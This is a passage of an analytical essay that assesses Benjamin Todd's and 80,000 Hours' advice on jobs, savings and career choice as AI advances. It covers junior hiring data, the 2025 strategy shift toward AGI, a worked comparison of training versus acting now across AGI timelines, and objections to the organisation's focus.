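However, Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall without AI replacing anyone. Firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms, which is equally consistent with a future in which managers replace juniors and one in which very little has changed. Most of the effect may still be to come. In Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, more than two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, and firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

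The weakness in junior hiring therefore fits Todd's forecast, although how much AI contributed to it is uncertain. None of these studies shows the predicted growth in managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest. They found that employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire through practice and mentoring, but those workers aren't necessarily managers. A proper test would count managers and juniors in the same firms before and after they adopted AI agents.

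The tacit-knowledge result supports Todd's advice to find a mentor. It also shows that leapfrogging may be hard, because entry-level jobs give many people the practice that employers now seem to value.

### Who gets the gains

Todd's account suggests that automation would affect well-paid office workers first, although a small class of managers could later take most of the gains if AI agents do the junior work. He cites the economist Mike Webb, who compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to find which work technology was likely to affect next. Webb and others found the greatest exposure in white-collar jobs around the 70th to 90th percentile of income, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year in the United States. Todd expects manual and service wages to keep pace with the economy until robots catch up. If they do, lower-paid workers could narrow the pay gap with many office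 workers for a time, unless displaced office workers crowd into their jobs.

Inequality could still widen within offices between people who direct AI and those it replaces. The American payroll data aren't yet enough to tell whether this will happen, because the changes have been mainly in employment rather than base pay.

Todd concedes that wealth will probably become more concentrated as automation continues, with much of it going to the 1% who own most capital. This can happen even while wages rise. For example, workers might receive 60 of 100 units of income and owners of capital 40. If output doubles and the workers' share falls to 40%, workers receive 80 and owners 120, so wages rise by a third while income from capital triples. Todd's article doesn't cover how society should respond, but he suggests that individuals own some capital.

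### Savings and other preparation

Six months before the article on jobs, Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI*, advised people to build up savings before wages collapse. He explained why in August 2025 on *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. He argued that people should prepare for the scenarios in which preparation helps, in response to the view that savings won't matter because AGI will bring either death or abundance. If AGI comes late, someone who has spent their savings has no pension, while a few years of extra spending might have bought them little more than some holidays.

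He also expects investment returns to rise sharply while companies race to build chips, robots and power stations, and said that savings might grow a hundredfold. Some goods, such as land or treatments that extend life, might still be expensive. He said that in a standard economic model of saving, even a large chance that money becomes useless justifies spending only 1% or 2% more than usual.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a very different rule. A person multiplies the normal amount of saving by their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire, so at a 40% chance they would save 40% of the normal amount. This rule gives little weight to savings in a world transformed by AI, although the post acknowledges that public support might be missing or inadequate there and that savings could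 grow rapidly. Todd thinks savings could matter most in those scenarios.

How far savings could support most workers depends heavily on investment returns. Saving $10,000 a year for ten years at 5% produces about $126,000. That would cover three or four years of modest living costs, but if it stayed invested at the same rate, it would provide only about $6,300 a year. If it grew a hundredfold, it would be worth over $12 million, but nobody can count on that, and the gains could go to a few companies that an ordinary saver doesn't own. Young people who can't find work are also the least able to save.

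An AI-generated abstract of Todd's 2024 post also lists long-term, fixed-rate debt as a possible advantage in an AGI boom. Someone who borrows $100,000 at 5% and earns 15% on it gains $10,000 a year. But borrowing to invest could easily leave a household less secure, because the repayments continue if the investments fall or the borrower loses their job, and job loss is the danger Todd wants people to prepare for.

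Todd also suggests seeking citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally. He expects governments to keep redistributing income, because welfare programmes are already large and voters would demand a share of the new wealth. He thinks the main danger is an authoritarian government that can ignore its people, and agreed that very fast change or a single dominant company could also prevent redistribution. On the podcast he guessed that someone entering the United States on a work visa could apply for citizenship after five to seven years. It can take much longer, because applicants generally need five years of permanent residence, which a work visa doesn't provide. Todd said he wasn't moving there himself because it was too big a personal sacrifice.

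Todd also recommends getting to know people who follow AI closely, and reading a few good sources at set times instead of scrolling through the news. During the war in Ukraine, he watched forecasts of the chance of a nuclear attack on London so he would know when to leave without following every headline. For mental health, he suggests exercise, time with friends, regular breaks from the internet, and a therapist or coach. He likes the idea of living in the countryside because it is calmer and might be safer in a pandemic or nuclear crisis.

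These habits would be useful even if AGI were decades away, unlike emigrating or borrowing to invest. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends Todd's guide but suggests spending no more than perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on emergency preparations before returning to helping prevent the disasters.

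## How to weigh pay against helping with AI risks

Someone who only wants a good salary can use most of Todd's advice on automation. But 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good, and it now thinks most of the best ways to do so involve AI. The same skills are often useful for earning well and doing good, but some well-paid jobs might make AI more dangerous.

### The 2025 change of strategy

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other areas. In March 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on making the transition to a world with AGI go well. It gives three reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI could arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people work on the risks. Laws and norms for AGI are still unsettled, so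 people who start now can influence them.

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd estimated that roughly 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, while 100,000 to a million work on making AI more capable. That is 50 to 1,000 people advancing AI for each person working on this risk. Because so few people work on the risk, an extra person can achieve more there, but only if there is useful work for them to do.

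To make room for AI, 80,000 Hours does little or no new research on careers unrelated to it. It also does less to build the community around effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. About 12 of its 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 focused on AI, and in 2025 it expected to raise that share to about 80% over two years. Its old articles stay online, and its job board still lists roles unrelated to AI. For roles in areas such as global health and animal welfare, it relies more on outside evaluators and accepts that it may miss newer organisations.

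By the time of the announcement, the organisation had a contract and a nearly finished text for a general careers book, which seems at odds with this strategy. It also expected the book to reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers, which could eventually lead some of them to AI. Todd told 80,000 Hours that most of the book is methods people can use whatever problem they care about.

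In the announcement, 80,000 Hours originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. After January 2026, it changed the wording to "within the next decade". It says in a footnote that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. That could mean 30% before 2030, 40% from 2030 to 2035 and 30% later, or it could mean 10%, 15% and 75%, which would make the case for urgency much weaker.

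### Where pay and impact coincide

Organisations working on AI risks are also short of the general skills that Todd expects to become more valuable. 80,000 Hours cites an unpublished September 2025 survey of over 20 AI safety organisations, which found that operations, communications and research management were the skills most in demand. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and his colleague Conor Barnes surveyed 38 leaders in the field, who had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who understand AI risk, and chiefs of staff. The two surveys may overlap, so they don't count as independent confirmation. But 80,000 Hours' review of management careers cites a grantmaker's survey that also found senior management and operations jobs the hardest to fill.

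People can also get paid for most of these skills outside work on AI risks. Any large company needs managers, recruiters and people who can explain what it does. Cybersecurity pays well commercially, and 80,000 Hours wants more of it to prevent the theft of advanced AI systems or dangerous biotechnology. Machine learning jobs pay some of the highest salaries, and many promising safety projects lack engineers. Policy skills also help with AI risks, though governments often pay less than the companies they regulate.

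Although skills are in short supply, Todd concedes that many of the jobs have a lot of applicants per place. Employers want both management experience and knowledge of AI risk, and experienced managers often fail early in the hiring process because they can't show that knowledge. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, and that AI is raising the standard they expect from people. An experienced manager who is willing to study the field may therefore have better prospects than a new graduate. However, one expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience from a candidate with the right strategic judgement.

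Moving into this work can still mean a pay cut. Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes describe it as an "impact sabbatical", a few years on a lower salary before returning to the private sector. A hypothetical manager who moves from a $200,000 salary to a $120,000 one loses $240,000 before tax over three years. They could instead keep the old job and donate $80,000 a year to the organisation that would have hired them. Donating does more good than taking the new job if the organisation can use the money to hire someone nearly as capable, and less if it can't find such a person at a salary it can afford.

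Todd thinks people underrate donations to work on AI risks. He cites METR's work on tracking how close AI is to automating AI research. In his May interviews, he said the group had 20 or 30 worthwhile projects but only enough staff for one to three. Extra money would help it pay for computing and recruit engineers, who could earn far more at AI companies. But 80,000 Hours says some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. If they do, skilled people will probably be scarcer than money, and the manager in the example should lean towards taking the job.

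### Where they part

The highest-paid work carries the greatest risk of harm. Todd warns in the 80,000 Hours chapter that working on the most advanced AI systems may speed up progress without helping society adapt. He recommends using machine-learning skills for safety research or to apply existing AI to social problems.

Safety research at a frontier AI company is harder to judge. These companies have some of the strongest safety teams, and their researchers can build what they learn into the products. But safety research sometimes makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. Todd also told The Cognitive Revolution that outside groups such as Redwood Research have done important work on controlling AI. He thinks much of the disagreement about working at these companies depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it's very likely and that safety research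 is hopeless see an indefinite pause in AI development as the only option. People are more willing to work inside the companies if they expect humanity to get through but want to improve the odds.

Todd doesn't settle the dispute, but he is suspicious of anyone who concludes that their most impactful job happens to be at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. "Like that's a very convenient place to be in, right?" he said. He wants them to have a concrete plan that they can carry out only from the inside, and to judge the company by its past decisions and whether it kept its commitments. Because people come to resemble their colleagues, he also suggests writing down in advance what would make them reconsider, and sharing it with friends who will hold them to it. This commitment is easier to keep if it names something the friends can check, such as the company releasing a model without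 a safety test it had promised.

A skill's pay and its impact can also differ because people disagree about which problems matter. Todd thinks almost everyone should accept his list of general skills. His specialist list, which includes AI governance, AI hardware and expertise on China, depends on his views about which problems are pressing and how AI is likely to develop. Someone most concerned about factory farming would still benefit from learning management, but would have little reason to study AI chips.

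### Whether these jobs will last

Many jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends are in research and engineering, where AI is improving fast. On the organisation's podcast, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Todd whether people who care about their own wages should become nurses or tradespeople instead. He replied that the part of AI research that still needs people is the bottleneck, so it will keep gaining value until AI is close to AGI. Someone who leaves too early would miss the best years. They could switch later to jobs where customers want a human, though displaced workers may crowd into those jobs.

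This argument is about the value of the work, not the number of jobs. If one researcher can direct ten AI agents, employers may compete harder for the best researchers while hiring fewer of the rest. MATS's finding that standards are rising suggests this has already begun in AI safety.

Todd thinks early automation matters less for people who mainly want to do good. They care most about the transition to AGI, and work that makes it safer is worth doing even if the job then disappears. He also doubts that self-interested people need a job that will last 40 years. If AI causes an existential catastrophe, their plan won't matter, and if it doesn't, society may become 100 or 1,000 times richer.

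The last step assumes that ordinary people receive some of the new wealth. Todd thinks they would be worse off than today only if inequality rose enormously and governments redistributed nothing. But even if he is right about the long run, someone could lose their job years before any of that wealth reached them. People with children or little savings therefore have more reason to value job security than his argument suggests.

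### Three timelines and when to act

How much time someone should spend on training depends partly on when AGI arrives. Todd plans for three scenarios. In the first, AI learns to do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, slower growth in computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, which he considers less likely, current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls for up to several decades.

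The short scenario relies on a feedback loop. Todd estimates that a company with an automated researcher could run the equivalent of about 10 million of them, and might make five years of progress in one. As evidence, he told 80,000 Hours that the AI research workforce has grown by 30–40% a year while the efficiency of algorithms has tripled each year. At those rates, algorithms become about 10 to 18 times more efficient in the time the workforce takes to double. But researchers also gained far more computing power, so their growing numbers can't explain all of the improvement, and millions of automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips.

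Todd weighs two trends in his rule for timing. People become more able to help as they gain career capital, but their leverage, or how much a given amount of effort achieves, falls as more people start working on AI risks. He therefore advises young people to plan for more than the shortest timeline, while established people can focus on the short one.

He describes the best moment to act as the point where rising ability and falling leverage cross. More exactly, if impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is falling. If leverage falls by 15% a year, someone whose ability grows by 30% a year should keep training, because 1.30 × 0.85 is more than 1. Someone whose ability grows by 10% a year should act, because 1.10 × 0.85 is less than 1.

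A student and an official might choose differently, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a short timeline, in which effort counts three times as much, and a 70% chance of a longer one. Training would raise the student's ability from 1 to 10, but the official's only from 10 to 12. The student's gain is in line with Todd's guess that ten years in government might make a graduate 10 to 100 times more able to help.

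| Person | Act now, for the short timeline | Train first, for the longer timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.3 × 3 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Official | 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 |

The student should train unless the chance of a short timeline is above 77%. The official's decision is much closer, and training is the better choice if the chance falls below about 29%. A small change in the forecast could therefore reverse the advice for the official but not for the student.

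The example assumes that each plan pays off only in its own scenario, but people who act now can carry on if AGI comes later. The official would then score another 7 in the longer timeline, for a total of 16. A student who started work now and learned as much on the job as in training would score 7.9, slightly more than if they trained first. A job that teaches well is therefore worth more than the table suggests, if the student can get one.

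The threefold multiplier is also open to dispute, and the official in the example should act now only if effort counts at least 2.8 times as much on the short timeline. In a rough research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research group Forethought agrees that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But longer ones give people time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. It concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately should probably still focus on shorter timelines, while funders have more leverage on longer ones.

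Todd may slightly overstate the case for training when time is short. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work after roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. If they achieve nothing during the training year, they complete 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work in five years, slightly less than the five they would have completed without training. They catch up after six years. But he thinks many people can improve by much more than 20%, and someone who doubles their productivity catches up after two years. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' survey thought one to three years of experience was plenty for a policy role, which makes this kind of training practical even on fairly short timelines.

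### Objections to the strategy

When 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked what would happen to its credibility if AI became impressive but levelled off before becoming transformative. The head of its web programme replied that its reputation might well suffer. She said that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and that 80,000 Hours would state its uncertainty openly. Her reply fairly addresses honesty, but it doesn't help readers who have already given up another career. For them, it matters more whether their new skills are useful elsewhere, as management skills are and a narrow AI specialism may not be.

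Others worried about causes that would lose attention. One commenter argued that newer groups couldn't quickly replace 80,000 Hours, which had built public trust over 13 years, and wanted a separate organisation for AI. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website, but its existing site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It still counts work on nuclear weapons and pandemics as relevant where that work reduces the dangers of a world with fast-advancing AI.

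Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, added that the organisation's purpose is to help solve pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. In the movement's 2024 survey, though, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a larger share than for anything else. *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a forum post, complained that the change came without warning. The writer had moved from clinical medicine towards preventing pandemics after finding the site's list of problems, and feared that newcomers would now feel pressure to work on AI. A commenter replied that the movement's institutions had long favoured AI and that it was better to say so openly. Openness helps people who already know what they want to work on, but everyone else still lacks the research that 80,000 Hours no longer does for them.

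The organisation has also not said what would make it change its strategy. In 2025 it promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI or about its own impact, and to set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction. The 80,000 Hours page still describes this as a plan. Meanwhile, it has moved its expected dates for AGI later but kept the strategy. That is reasonable if AGI in the early 2030s still justifies concentrating on AI, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell how much later the dates would have to be for the strategy to change.
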